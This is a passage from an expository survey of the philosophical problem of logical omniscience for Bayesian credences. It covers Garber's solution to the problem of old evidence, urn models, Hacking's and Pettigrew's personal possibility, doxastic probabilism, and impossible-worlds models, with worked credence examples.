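Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, bases an objection on this weakness. He imagines a stubborn old-fashioned Bayesian who insists that whenever a scientist's credence in H rises, she must have learned some sentence, and who names the unknown sentence after H and E. That is not a solution, and Garber's proposal improves on it only if his new atom means that H implies E. Requiring the atom to obey modus ponens doesn't guarantee that meaning, because "H and E" obeys it too.

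Garber had suggested that the atom might also stand for other relations, such as E being a positive instance of H. Van Fraassen replies that those relations don't even satisfy modus ponens. For example, a gas with pressure 2, volume 4 and temperature 8/r is a positive instance of the law that pressure times volume equals a constant r times temperature. But the law could be true without any gas having those values.

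The obvious extra requirement is a version of conditional proof, the rule that someone who can derive E from H may conclude that H entails E. The best counterpart for credences that Van Fraassen finds is that a reasoner should be certain of "A entails B" if, whatever she might learn, she would never give weight to A being true and B false. But conditionalization never restores weight to a world that has lost it. So if the scientist is already certain of E, she must also be certain that H entails E, for every H, and cannot later discover it.

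He also proves that, given modus ponens, this requirement reduces "A entails B" to the ordinary "if A then B". Modus ponens rules out giving weight to worlds where "A entails B" is true and "if A then B" is false. Now suppose the reasoner learns "if A then B". She then gives no weight to A being true without B, so the new requirement makes her certain of "A entails B". That could not happen if she had given any weight to worlds where "if A then B" is true and "A entails B" is false. The two sentences therefore always have the same credence.

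A defender of Garber can reject the extra requirement because it equates being certain of E with having derived E from H. Astronomers were certain of Mercury's motion decades before anyone could have derived it from Einstein's equations. But the defender still needs a weaker requirement that would make the atom mean entailment. The rule that entailments form chains is not enough, since "H and E" also obeys it. Garber considers another optional rule, that "A entails B" has credence 1 whenever B follows from A by truth tables alone. This rule excludes "H and E", but "if H then E" obeys it and the other rules.

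Glymour raised a different doubt when Garber showed him an early version of the idea. He agreed that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but he thought the interesting question was what kind of connection it is, and that changes in credence were a by-product. Garber answers that connections are too easy to find for credence to matter so little. On Glymour's own theory of evidence, almost any data support almost any hypothesis given a suitable extra assumption, so figures from a sociological study could support an equation in physics. Garber thinks scientists' prior credences explain why they take some of these connections seriously and ignore the rest.

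### Later solutions of the same kind

Richard Jeffrey, who renamed the difficulty "the problem of new explanation", tried to say when learning that H entails E must raise credence in H. He added a second atom, "H entails not-E". Suppose that E is certain and that H cannot entail both E and not-E. By modus ponens, credence in H given "H entails not-E" is 0. Suppose also that learning only that H entails one or the other would not lower credence in H. Credence in H after learning this is a weighted average of credence in H given "H entails E" and credence in H given "H entails not-E". Since the second is 0, the first must be higher than the average, and therefore higher than the original credence. For example, if credence in H is 0.4 both before and after learning that H entails one or the other, and the two are equally likely, then learning that H entails E raises it to 0.8.

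This makes some use of modus ponens, but the rise now depends on the assumption about "one or the other". In 1992 John Earman suggested assuming instead that H is more credible if it entails E than if it entails neither E nor not-E. That is more natural, though it comes close to assuming the result.

Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, drop the demand for strict entailment. Their new sentence is "H adequately explains E", which allows for theories that make the evidence likely without implying it. They assume, roughly, that H is more credible in the cases where it explains E than in the cases where it doesn't, whether or not a rival hypothesis also explains E. Credence in H given that it explains E is an average over the better cases, so it must exceed the original credence. They no longer need the modus ponens condition or the claim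 that the new sentence expresses a logical truth. This improves the theory of evidence but makes the solution less informative about ignorance of logic.

Kinney argues in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* that Hartmann and Fitelson's solution, and a similar one by Jan Sprenger, are either unsound or under-motivated. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no approach of this kind can solve the problem and that the classical theory already contains a straightforward answer. Eva and Hartmann (2019) offer another account in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, on which a hypothesis gains support when people become more confident that it is the only way to account for what they already know.

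If Howson is right, Einstein's case gives no reason to abandon logical omniscience. But people still discover entailments, and their credences change when they do, so a theory of logical ignorance would need something like Garber's atom even if the philosophy of science did not.

### Worlds that go wrong only when quantifiers are nested

Garber's worlds put almost no constraints on how sentences with "every" and "some" fit together. Hintikka proposed worlds with more structure. According to Jago's *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (2006), Hintikka had accepted omniscience for an idealized notion of knowledge in his 1962 book, arguing that people cannot defensibly deny a consequence of what they know once someone has shown them the argument. In *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated* (1975), Hintikka instead denied that every world a person considers possible is logically possible,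 since some worlds look possible because their contradictions lie too deep for that person to find. Veikko Rantala gave these worlds a mathematical form, the urn model.

We can treat a sentence as a game between a verifier, who tries to show that it is true, and a falsifier, who tries to show that it is false. The verifier draws an individual from an urn at "some", and the falsifier draws one at "every". The verifier chooses which part to continue with at "X or Y", the falsifier chooses at "X and Y", and the players swap roles at "not". The sentence is true if the verifier can always win. If the urn's contents are the same at every draw, the same sentences are true as in ordinary logic. In an urn model the contents may change between draws, but every individual is available at the first draw and the urn is never empty.

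Suppose there are two people. Ann knows herself and Ben, while Ben knows only himself. Consider the sentence "everyone knows someone who knows everyone", which takes three draws. In ordinary logic it is false: the falsifier draws Ben, the verifier has to answer with Ben, since Ben knows nobody else, and the falsifier then draws Ann, whom Ben doesn't know. Now let the urn contain both people for the first two draws but only Ben at the third. If the falsifier starts with Ann, the verifier answers with Ann, who knows Ben. If the falsifier starts with Ben, the verifier answers with Ben, who knows himself. The verifier always wins, so the sentence is true. (Jago's version of the example leaves the other person in the urn, but then the sentence stays false.)

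This world is impossible because it is also true there that somebody knows only himself and is not the only person, which contradicts the sentence about everyone. But the sentence about somebody takes only two draws, and a person who can follow only two would not notice anything wrong.

The depth of a sentence is the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another, and so the largest number of draws it can require. If the urn stays full for the first d draws, the model agrees with ordinary logic on every sentence of depth d or less. Hintikka uses d to measure a person's logical competence. The worlds possible for that person are the urn models that stay full for at least d draws, so the person can miss logical truths of greater depth.

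The connectives hold in all of these models. Jago reports a theorem of Rantala's that every propositional tautology is true in all of them, and he counts this against the approach, since everyone must still know every tautology, however long. Hintikka and Rantala were writing about knowledge, but the point also applies to credence. Weights spread over urn models would produce credences that obey the truth tables, and that obey all the laws of logic for shallow sentences, with doubt only about deeper ones.

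Jago also objects to the measure of competence. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem of depth n. If that gives her competence n, she must also know every shallower consequence of what she knows, including ones that have nothing to do with her theorem. If it doesn't, the number doesn't measure her competence. Moreover, because a full urn agrees with ordinary logic, someone of competence d who knows axioms of depth d or less must know every theorem of that depth, even if the only proofs run to thousands of pages. The difficulty of a theorem depends on much more than how its quantifiers are nested, so an account using these worlds allows mistakes about some easy theorems but rules out mistakes about some very hard ones.

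### Coherence within a limited stock of sentences

Pettigrew lists the logician Haim Gaifman alongside Garber among those who weaken the standard theory to allow for logical ignorance. In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, Gaifman assigned probabilities to only a limited set of arithmetical statements and required coherence only within that set. The reasoner's probabilities need not respect a deduction that passes through sentences outside it.

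For example, let n be a particular odd number with a hundred digits. Arithmetic settles whether n is prime, so a logically omniscient reasoner has credence 1 or 0 that it is. Someone who hasn't tested n can use the fact that about one in 115 odd numbers of that length is prime. Let the stock contain "n is prime", "n is divisible by 3" and "if n is divisible by 3, then n is not prime", with credences of 1/115, 1/3 and 1. These are coherent. If the reasoner then adds up the digits and finds that 3 does not divide n, she can conditionalize on this truth of arithmetic as she would on the result of an experiment. Doing so removes a third of the weight, none of it from worlds where n is prime, and raises her credence that n is prime to about 1/77.

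The restriction makes ignorance possible because the stock leaves out the calculations that would settle the question. If the reasoner adds a complete calculation showing that some larger number divides n, and is certain of each step, coherence inside the enlarged stock requires credence 0 that n is prime. She cannot keep her old credences, be certain of those steps, and remain coherent. She has to revise her old credences, and coherence alone does not determine how. Garber made the same complaint about Good's evolving probabilities. What coherence requires of her therefore depends heavily on which sentences the stock contains and when she adds new ones.

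The forum post *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?* defends an even simpler restriction. It proposes a language that describes points of space and time and contains no mathematics, and argues that a reasoner who uses it needs only "Boolean omniscience", meaning certainty about truth-table tautologies. One commenter objects that such a reasoner lacks any credence in Fermat's last theorem, rather than having one below 1. Garber's atoms avoid this objection because they let the reasoner include the mathematical sentence and still doubt it.

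Another commenter argues that mathematics can enter indirectly. The post's author had also mentioned Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that weights computer programs by their length. One of those programs searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and prints the reasoner's current observations if it finds one. To know how well this program fits the observations, the reasoner has to know whether it ever prints anything, which depends on whether the theorem is true. The post's author accepted this as a powerful counterexample.

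### The cost of keeping the truth tables

Certainty about all tautologies is a heavy demand. To show that a formula is not a tautology, a person needs only one row of its truth table where it is false, and that row is quick to check. Confirming that no such row exists is harder. Recognising tautologies is a co-NP-complete problem, so a fast method for it would also provide fast methods for a large family of other problems. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. Such a method exists only if P equals NP, which is an open question.

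Defenders of the compromise have two good replies. The first is that full logical omniscience is far more demanding, because a truth table always gives the right answer eventually, while no algorithm does so for every sentence of first-order logic. The second is Garber's calculator, which has only eight rows to consider when there are three atoms. But the tables for his problems grow quickly. Ten hypotheses, ten pieces of evidence and an entailment sentence for each pair make 120 atoms, so the full table has 2^120 rows. Some methods avoid checking every row, but no known method is fast in every case.

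The compromise also seems to require certainty about too much, because some of the logic that people learn consists of tautologies. Under it, Pettigrew's student would be irrational for being unsure of Peirce's law while drawing up its truth table. Garber partly answers this by distinguishing truth from validity. In his system, the student must be certain that "if A then B" is true when it is a tautology, but she may doubt the separate sentence "A entails B", which means that the conditional is valid. He concedes that this combination looks odd and offers an optional rule requiring certainty about both. He thinks little would be lost by adopting the rule, because the entailments that matter in science usually depend on "every" and "some".

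That may be true of Einstein, but it does not help the student, whose doubt is about the law itself. Garber's method lets her enter Peirce's law into the calculator as a single letter and have any credence in it she likes. But the calculator would no longer connect the law with p and q, so the truth values she works out row by row would not affect her credence unless she built the connection into her prior. And if she may do this with Peirce's law, she may do it with "A or not A". Whether a tautology must have credence 1 would then depend on how she chose to write it down. Pettigrew argues that Garber's approach covers only one of two ways people learn logic.

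## The view that the worlds are those a person has not ruled out

Garber allowed for ignorance of logic by representing a structured sentence with a single letter. Sixteen years earlier, Hacking had proposed a more general remedy in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). He kept the betting argument but changed the worlds it ranges over. A world is personally possible for someone if she has not yet ruled it out by experience or reasoning, and such a world may break any law of logic that she has not yet applied.

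### Hacking's test for incoherence

Hacking attaches credences to sentences, so a person can be certain of "A or not A" and still doubt Peirce's law, although the two are true at exactly the same classical worlds.

Hacking reads "possible" as "not known to be false", and denies that people know everything that follows from what they know. Someone can know X, and know "if X then Y", without knowing Y, because she has never put the two together. "Not Y" is then still possible for her, even though a single use of modus ponens would exclude it. Hacking distinguishes six readings of "possible", running from this personal one to God's. The more people are assumed to know, the fewer possibilities remain open and the stricter the test of coherence.

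On the traditional test, a person's credences are incoherent if some set of bets is sure to lose her money. Hacking adds that she is incoherent only if someone who knows no more than she does could be sure of winning.

This changes the verdict on the woman who had credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in "A or B". Suppose she knows the second sentence only as C and hasn't noticed that it is "A or B". Her two bets win $0.90 if A is true and C is false. A bookmaker who knows only what she knows can't rule out that outcome, so he can't be sure of winning. He could be sure if he noticed that C is "A or B", but then he would be using information that she lacks. Similarly, someone who has already heard the result of a horse race can be sure of winning a bet against someone who hasn't, but that doesn't show that the loser's credences were irrational.

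### The price of a calculation

Savage had asked how the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. Hacking answers with a bettor who faces a problem in binary arithmetic and can back one of three answers. Her credences in them are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the prizes for backing the right one are $2, $2 and $4. Whichever she guesses, she expects to win $0.80, because 0.4 × $2 and 0.2 × $4 come to the same amount. If she calculates first, she will back the right answer whatever it turns out to be, so she expects

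0.4 × $2 + 0.4 × $2 + 0.2 × $4 = $2.40

Calculating is therefore worth $1.60 to her. If each step costs $0.25, six steps cost $1.50 and leave her ten cents better off than guessing. Seven steps cost $1.75, so she should guess.

The sum works only because she gives weight to all three answers, even though arithmetic rules out two of them. It also requires that she can estimate the number of steps before she starts, which is easy for routine arithmetic. For an open conjecture, she would also need credences about the length of the proof.

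### How learning removes worlds

Pettigrew turns Hacking's idea into a full theory of credence and learning. He starts from a rough account of rationality as doing the best one can with limited resources, judged from one's own limited perspective. The activist Stokely Carmichael was the same man as Kwame Ture, so it is impossible for one to have been a protégé of the organiser Ella Baker and the other not. Someone who has never learned that they were the same man may not have ruled out a world where this happened. Pettigrew thinks she isn't irrational merely because an option other than the one she chose would be better at every world where the two are one man. He thinks the same of someone who hasn't reasoned long enough to rule out a world where the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely many primes.

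He requires only that each world make every sentence in which the person has a credence either true or false, and he takes no position on what the worlds are made of. Unlike Hacking, he defines them by what the person's experience and reasoning have not ruled out, rather than by what she knows, since some philosophers doubt that people have states of knowledge or belief over and above their credences. Whether an experience rules out a world can depend on what she has ruled out before. For example, hearing that South Africa won the 2019 Rugby World Cup rules out an English victory only for someone who has already learned that just one team can win and that South Africa and England are different teams.

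Pettigrew calls his norm Personal Probabilism. It requires a person's credences to be a weighted average of the worlds that are personally possible for them at the time. It follows from the same theorems about bets and accuracy as the traditional norm, but with W as the set of personally possible worlds. The norm becomes stricter as the person learns. Let a, b and c again be the credences in A, B and C.

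| What the person has learned | Assignments still open | What her credences must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how A, B and C are connected | All eight | Any values from 0 to 1 |
| C is "A or B" | The four that obey the table for "or" | c is at least a, at least b, and at most a + b |
| A and B also exclude each other | The three of those where A and B are not both true | c = a + b |

The woman's credences satisfy the first row of the table and violate the second, because her credence in C is lower than her credence in A. So she may keep these credences only until she notices what C is.

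### Learning without a sentence to learn

Garber's scientist learns logic by becoming certain of a sentence, "H entails E", in which she already had a credence. Pettigrew agrees that some logical learning works like this. If the scientist had credences only in H and E, she could at most rule out the world where H is true and E is false. When E is old evidence, she is already certain of E, so that world has no weight.

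But the woman who notices that C is "A or B" has no credence in any sentence that states this. She just rules out four worlds. Garber's own scientist may be in the same position if she has credences in H, E and "H entails E" but hasn't yet grasped how the third relates to the other two. To grasp it, she must rule out the one assignment where H and "H entails E" are true and E is false, and none of her three sentences is false only there. Adding a fourth sentence to describe the connection doesn't help, because it doubles the number of assignments and she would first have to learn what the new sentence means.

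For these cases Pettigrew uses a rule called superconditioning, which other philosophers had applied to experiences that no sentence available to a person fully captures. The person's credences must come from some set of weights on the worlds still open to her. When learning removes some of those worlds, she scales up the remaining weights and calculates her new credences from them.

In his example, a person knows that C is "A or B" and has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". She is about to find out whether A and B are both true.

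| World | Weight before | Weight if A and B are not both true |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

If she learns that they are not both true, her credences become 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10. If she learns that both are true, all three become 1.

A person who plans to respond differently exposes herself to a sure loss, even if her credences are coherent both before and after. Suppose she plans to move to credences of 0.2 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.7 in "A or B" on learning that A and B are not both true. Today, at prices she considers fair, she sells a $2.40 bet on A for $0.60, buys a $9.60 bet on B for $6.40, and sells a $9.60 bet on "A or B" for $7.20. That leaves her with $1.40. If she later learns that A and B are not both true, she buys a $12 bet on A for $2.40.

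If A and B are both true, she pays out $12 and collects $9.60, so her $1.40 becomes a loss of $1. In the other three worlds, the payouts on all her bets cancel, and she again loses $1 because she spent $2.40 on the last bet. Pettigrew proves that a plan avoids every loss of this kind if and only if it follows superconditioning. He proves a parallel result for accuracy, adding the inaccuracy of the old credences to that of the new ones.

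In this example the three credences determine the four weights. They don't determine the weights when all eight assignments are open, and the rule then permits some strange responses. A person with credence 1/2 in each of A, B and C might weight all eight assignments equally. Learning that C is "A or B" would then leave her credences in A and B at 1/2 and raise her credence in C to 3/4. But she could have the same three credences by giving a quarter of the weight to each of four assignments: all three true, only A true, only B true, and only C true. Of these, just the first fits the truth table for "or", so the same discovery would make her certain of A, B and C. Both responses follow the rule, but it is hard to see how learning what C means could be a reason to become certain of A. The theory would need a restriction on the weights to exclude the second response, and the dominance arguments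 don't supply one.

### The person who never bothers to reason

One objection is that if logical ignorance is rational, a person who never works anything out might seem to be beyond criticism, whereas the traditional view at least gives her an ideal to approach. Hacking and Pettigrew both answer with I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a later decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) recounts how Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson each anticipated the theorem.

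To prove this, suppose a person must choose an option on Wednesday and can find out on Tuesday which of several groups of worlds contains the actual one. If she finds out, she will choose the option with the highest expected value given that group, so she expects to do at least as well there as she would have by choosing in ignorance. Since this holds for every group, it also holds for the average over the groups, weighted by her credence in each. She expects to do strictly better if her original choice is not the best in some group to which she gives positive credence. The proof doesn't require the worlds to obey logic, so it applies to calculation as well as observation.

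Reasoning usually takes effort, so Pettigrew says that a person must do it when the expected gain outweighs the effort. A competent adult who is unsure of "if not (A or B), then not A" is open to criticism because a moment's thought would settle it. Pettigrew has taught logic for years and would be irrational to doubt De Morgan's laws, which relate "and", "or" and "not". A first-year student might not be irrational to doubt them, since deriving them would take her more effort. Pettigrew therefore doesn't need to draw a general boundary between obvious and subtle truths of logic.

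Accuracy can also replace money here. Someone with credence 1/2 in a theorem expects a squared error of 0.25 if she leaves the question open and 0 if she settles it. To say how much effort that improvement is worth, she needs to know how much she values accuracy relative to everything else she values.

The reply works well against a lazy person who admits that she might be wrong, but it is much weaker against an overconfident one, because she measures the expected gain from reasoning by her own credences. If Hacking's bettor had credences of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, she would expect $1.96 from guessing the first answer and $2.02 from calculating. The six-cent difference wouldn't pay for a single step, even if the first answer were wrong. Personal Probabilism allows those credences as readily as the original ones, as long as all three answers are still open to her. The reply is also limited when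 several sets of weights fit a person's credences, since Pettigrew regards reasoning as clearly obligatory only if it is worthwhile on all of them.

### Whether omniscience returns one level up

Personal Probabilism still requires a person to be certain of every sentence that is true at all the worlds she has not ruled out. Critics ask whether she might fail to notice that a sentence is true at all these worlds, just as she might fail to notice that a formula is a tautology. Pettigrew replies that the cases differ, because a world is excluded only when her own thinking has ruled it out, which cannot happen without her realising it.

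That is plausible for a single piece of reasoning, but a person can rule out worlds on separate occasions. Suppose she learns X on Monday, which removes every assignment where X is false. On Tuesday she learns "if X then Y", which removes those where the conditional is false. If she has also ruled out every assignment that breaks the truth table for "if", only assignments where Y is true remain, and the norm requires her to be certain of Y. Yet she may never have combined what she learned on the two days, and Hacking wanted to allow this kind of ignorance.

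Pettigrew can reply that knowing the truth table for "if" in general doesn't rule out an assignment that breaks it for X and Y until the person applies the table to those two sentences. This reply preserves the person's ignorance, but it depends on what counts as applying the table. Pettigrew sets that question aside, as Bayesians usually do with the question of how evidence arrives, and suggests that Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper's models of step-by-step inference could answer it.

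Even a person who knows which worlds are open to her may not know whether her credences are a weighted average of them, because that is a mathematical question. Williams (2018) defends a theory close to Pettigrew's in *Rational Illogicality*, and accepts that someone can violate the norm without being able to find out. The general proof that more accurate credences exist doesn't construct them, and a person who hasn't ruled out intuitionistic mathematics, which rejects some proofs of that kind, may reasonably distrust it. Williams still calls her irrational, on the grounds that the usual tools for handling uncertainty stop working when credences aren't such an average. So this view still requires some omniscience, though about a person's own credences and open worlds rather than the whole of logic.

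### Doubt about which logic is correct

Hacking's bettor is short of time, but Williams is interested in people whose doubts would remain however much they calculated. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". If L is true, then what it states is correct, so it is not true. If L is not true, then what it states is correct, so it is true. A person can therefore derive a contradiction from "L or not L".

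In Williams's story, Ada concludes that "L or not L" is not a law of logic and gives it credence 0. Beth gives it credence 1 and rejects the principle that L is true if and only if L, which the derivation uses. A third person finds both positions reasonable, can't tell which is right, and gives "L or not L" credence 0.5. Ada and Beth both think that rationality requires an extreme credence, so both must call the third person irrational.

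Williams thinks her attitude is sensible. If Ada and Beth disagreed about whether Valentin was in the kitchen or the garden, nobody would object to a credence of 0.5. He therefore includes among her open worlds one that fits Ada's logic and one that fits Beth's, and her credence is an average of the 0 and the 1. He calls this view doxastic probabilism ("doxastic" means "relating to belief").

Williams argues that it is too weak to require people to obey a law of logic only when they know that it is one, though this might seem simpler than using such worlds. Sally has read some apparent counterexamples to modus ponens but is still 0.8 confident that the rule is valid. She is certain of A and becomes certain of "if A then C", but her credence in C stays at 0.5. She has made a mistake, but she hasn't violated a norm that applies only to known laws, because 0.8 is too low for knowledge. Weights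 on worlds explain the mistake. Modus ponens holds at worlds with a total weight of 0.8, and A and "if A then C" are true at all of them, so C must be too, and her credence in C should be at least 0.8.

The explanation assumes that Sally's 0.8 credence in "modus ponens is valid" is the weight she gives to worlds that obey modus ponens. But a world that can break any logical law could make that sentence true, along with A and "if A then C", and still make C false. If Sally has not ruled out such worlds, her 0.8 credence places no limit on her credence in C.

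### Whether anyone could break the rule

Dogramaci suspects that a norm of this kind forbids nothing. His target is Williams's version, on which the worlds open to a person are those that, for her, might be actual. He imagines a logic student who has followed a proof and accepts all its premises, but is still unsure of the conclusion. She can say that, for her, the conclusion might be false, and then she has broken no rule. Someone else gives credence 1/2 to rain, 1/2 to snow and 3/4 to "rain or snow". If rain and snow exclude each other, 3/4 is too low, but an observer can always suppose that she has not ruled out a day with both. Dogramaci thinks it is never correct to call a person irrational when we could avoid the charge just by crediting her with another open possibility. He admits that he has no argument for this premise.

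Pettigrew replies that Dogramaci has confused two claims. Even if there is no sentence that everyone must be certain of, it doesn't follow that nobody must be certain of anything. Pettigrew has derived many times the law that "if p then q" implies "if not q, then not p", so he has ruled out every world where it fails. Such reasoning normally makes him certain. If one day it failed to do so and left him with credence 0.5 in the law, he would be violating the norm.

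This answers the charge only if something other than a person's credences settles which worlds are open to her. For Pettigrew, the history of her reasoning settles this. Williams, who commented on a draft of Dogramaci's paper, suggested instead that if a person accepts a logic, her open worlds are only those the logic allows. But then someone who accepts classical logic and is confident of the axioms of arithmetic would have to be confident of Fermat's last theorem, even without a proof. That restores the original problem, and Williams himself is wary of claiming that his view solves it. Pettigrew's view avoids this result because a person can accept a logic without having reasoned through its consequences.

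Pettigrew's view faces a difficulty about what it takes to rule out a world. He suggests, without committing himself, that a person rules out a world when she uses a reliable process that eliminates it. But Christensen's repeated checks of his proof of T were presumably reliable, so on this account he would have to be certain of T and bet his house on it. Pettigrew could say instead that Christensen's doubts about his own reasoning stop him from ruling out some worlds where T is false. But people can nearly always doubt their own reasoning a little. If such doubts are enough to stop a person from ruling out a world, few proofs rule anything out, and Dogramaci's charge regains much of its force.

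### Rules for reasoning in place of worlds

Dogramaci keeps Hacking's link to knowledge but drops the worlds. He reads Hacking as requiring a person to be certain only of what she knows to be a logical truth, and requiring her credences in two sentences to add up only when she knows that the sentences exclude each other. He adds Harman's condition that she has considered the sentences, or ought to have. He also replaces what she knows with what she is in a position to know, so that she can't escape the requirement by refusing to believe something obvious. She is in a position to know what follows by one simple step, but she needs a proof to be in a position to know a remote theorem.

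In *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, Dogramaci (2018) argues that these norms are incomplete because they concern only the credences a person ends up with. He points out that someone can have good support for a belief and still hold it irrationally, like a person who has read a sound study of the benefits of coffee but believes in them out of wishful thinking. He regards 1/10 as a perfectly rational credence that the trillionth digit of pi is a 2. One person might arrive at it by counting the possible digits and another because 1/10 is her lucky number, but the same weights on worlds would represent both.

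Dogramaci therefore proposes dynamic norms, which tell people how to revise their credences by reasoning. Suppose a person is considering A and C, is in a position to know that A is never true without C, and is less confident of C than of A. She must use that knowledge to raise her credence in C or lower her credence in A. Similarly, a detective who knows that either the butler or the maid, but not both, committed a murder must adjust the two credences until they add up to 1. Dogramaci is open to the idea that a creature who followed the right rules constantly and without error would end up with coherent credences, but he denies that anyone has to be such a creature.

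These norms fit how people learn from a proof, and the student who follows one and ignores it clearly violates them. The woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 must change at least one of them when she learns what C is, but the norm doesn't determine which one or by how much. Garber made the same complaint about Good's evolving probabilities. The norms also don't cover Sally, who isn't in a position to know that modus ponens is valid. Dogramaci presents his list as a start and leaves conditional credences, which Williams uses to explain Sally's mistake, to be treated elsewhere. Christensen's case is a problem for Dogramaci too, because he requires credence 1 in whatever a person can know from the evidence she is considering. He accepts this consequence in ordinary life and thinks he should have credence 1 that he has hands.

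## The view that any assignment of true and false may count as a world

On a more radical view than Hacking's and Pettigrew's, any assignment of true and false to sentences may count as a world, even one that makes "A and B" true and A false, or one that makes every sentence false. Whether an assignment counts does not depend on what anyone has ruled out. On Hacking's and Pettigrew's view, every assignment is open to a person before she starts to reason, and her reasoning then rules some out.

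Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, credits a 1982 paper by Veikko Rantala with first using such worlds explicitly against logical omniscience. These worlds are much less constrained than Rantala's earlier urn models, in which the connectives always hold. Graham Priest calls them "open" because they need not be closed under any rule of inference. An open world can contain the premises of an argument without its conclusion.

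In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella add impossible worlds to the ordinary, classical ones. Each impossible world has a list of sentences, which can be any sentences at all, and a sentence is true at that world if it is on the list. As before, a person knows whatever is true at every world she considers possible. If she considers only one world possible, and its list contains just "snow is white", she knows that snow is white and nothing else, not even that snow is white or not white.

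Some theorists keep one restriction, that every world must be maximal. A maximal world makes each sentence or its negation true, and perhaps both. Credences in A and "not A" must then add up to at least 1. This excludes someone who has credence 0.1 in each because she has never thought about the matter. Elliott shows that without this restriction, credences can take any values from 0 to 1.

### Why only the limits of 0 and 1 remain

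Halpern and Pucella keep the usual rule that the weights of worlds are nonnegative and sum to 1. They find that once impossible worlds can have weight, a tautology need not have credence 1, and the credences in A and "not A" need not add up to 1. The only remaining constraint on the credence in a sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1, which follows from the rule for weights.

Suppose a woman has credence 0.7 in A and 0.6 in "not A". These weights produce her credences:

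| A | "not A" | Weight before | Weight after learning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| true | false | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| false | true | 0.18 | 0 |
| false | false | 0.12 | 0 |

The four weights, in order, are 0.7 × 0.6, 0.7 × 0.4, 0.3 × 0.6 and 0.3 × 0.4. The same method works for any finite list of sentences and any credences in them. A world's weight is the product of one factor for each sentence. The factor is the credence in the sentence if the world makes it true, and 1 minus that credence if it doesn't. When we add up the weights of the worlds where a given sentence is true, the products of the other sentences' factors sum to 1, so the total is the credence in that sentence.

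These weights make every sentence independent of every other. When the woman learns A, she removes the last two rows and divides the others by 0.7. Her credence in "not A" is still 0.42/0.70 = 0.6, so she is certain of A and also thinks "not A" more likely than not.

Elliott gives a different recipe, which needs fewer worlds. To produce credences x, y and z in three sentences, with x the largest and z the smallest, he gives weight z to the world where all three are true, y − z to the one where only the first two are, x − y to the one where only the first is, and 1 − x to the one where none is. For the woman's credences of 0.7 in A and 0.6 in "not A", the recipe gives weight 0.6 to the world where both are true, 0.1 to the one where only A is, and 0.3 to the one where neither is. Learning A then raises her credence in "not A" to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

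Her two credences add up to 1.3, so at least 0.3 of the weight must lie on worlds where A and "not A" are both true. If exactly 0.3 lies there, learning A would lower her credence in "not A" to about 0.43. With more weight on those worlds, her new credence in "not A" could be anything up to about 0.86.

The dominance arguments give no reason to prefer any of these weights over the others, or even to reject the woman's credences. She would pay $1.30 for two $1 bets, one on A and one on "not A". At every classical world exactly one bet pays, and she loses $0.30. But if any assignment may count as a world, W includes assignments where both bets pay and she gains $0.70. De Finetti's theorem still applies, but every set of credences between 0 and 1 is now a weighted average of the assignments in W, so the theorem rules none of them out.

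Any logical competence must therefore come from the weights. Suppose the weights in the table were 0.01, 0.69, 0.29 and 0.01. The woman would have credence 0.70 in A and 0.30 in "not A", and learning A would lower her credence in "not A" to about 0.014. She would reason well for practical purposes without being certain of any law of logic. But the definition of a world doesn't favour these weights over the original ones. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, observes that worlds where "anything goes" make it easy to model agents who cannot perform even the most elementary deductions. It is much harder to model someone who is competent but not omniscient, and some philosophers try to do so by admitting only worlds whose errors are subtle.

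### What the freedom is good for

The same freedom is the view's main attraction. Whatever mistakes a person makes, some way of weighting the worlds fits her credences, so the theory never has to describe her as more logical than she is.

Halpern and Pucella compare impossible worlds with three other ways to represent ignorance of logic. One lists the sentences a person knows. Another adds a condition of awareness, so that she knows a sentence only if she is aware of it and it is true at all the worlds she considers possible. A third uses an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "don't know". All four can represent the same states of knowledge, provided the person need not consider any ordinary world possible, but they differ once probabilities are added. Awareness limits what a person knows, but it doesn't affect the weights, which still lie on ordinary worlds. Two equivalent sentences therefore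 have the same probability even if she is unaware that they are equivalent, whereas with impossible worlds their probabilities can differ.

Impossible worlds also fit some cases of ignorance more naturally. In Halpern and Pucella's example, Alice doesn't know whether a number n is prime. Intuitively, she considers two worlds, one where n is prime and one where it isn't, and one of them is arithmetically impossible. A model with only ordinary worlds would have to describe her with a single world, such as one where n is prime and she is not aware of it. That describes her inability to compute the answer but leaves out her belief that it could go either way.

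The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a post called "Why Not Impossible Worlds?", has argued that a person who realises she can make errors in logic seems irrational if she considers no impossible worlds. If she knows that some world is impossible, Hanson thinks she should treat this as information and not as part of her prior. Her prior would then be very broad, and what she learns would narrow it. The argument gives her a good reason to include worlds that match errors she might make, but much less reason to include one where "A and B" is true and A is false, if she has never made that mistake and can hardly imagine making it.

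The worlds are also hard to describe. Suppose n is composite, and Alice understands multiplication. If the world where she takes n to be prime contains two smaller numbers whose product is n, she would find them by looking closely enough. If it doesn't, multiplication doesn't work there as she understands it. Halpern and Pucella suggest that people don't picture worlds in such detail. If Alice cares about k numbers, they give her 2^k worlds. Each contains ordinary arithmetic plus an arbitrary label of "prime" or "not prime" for each of the k numbers, which need not agree with the arithmetic.

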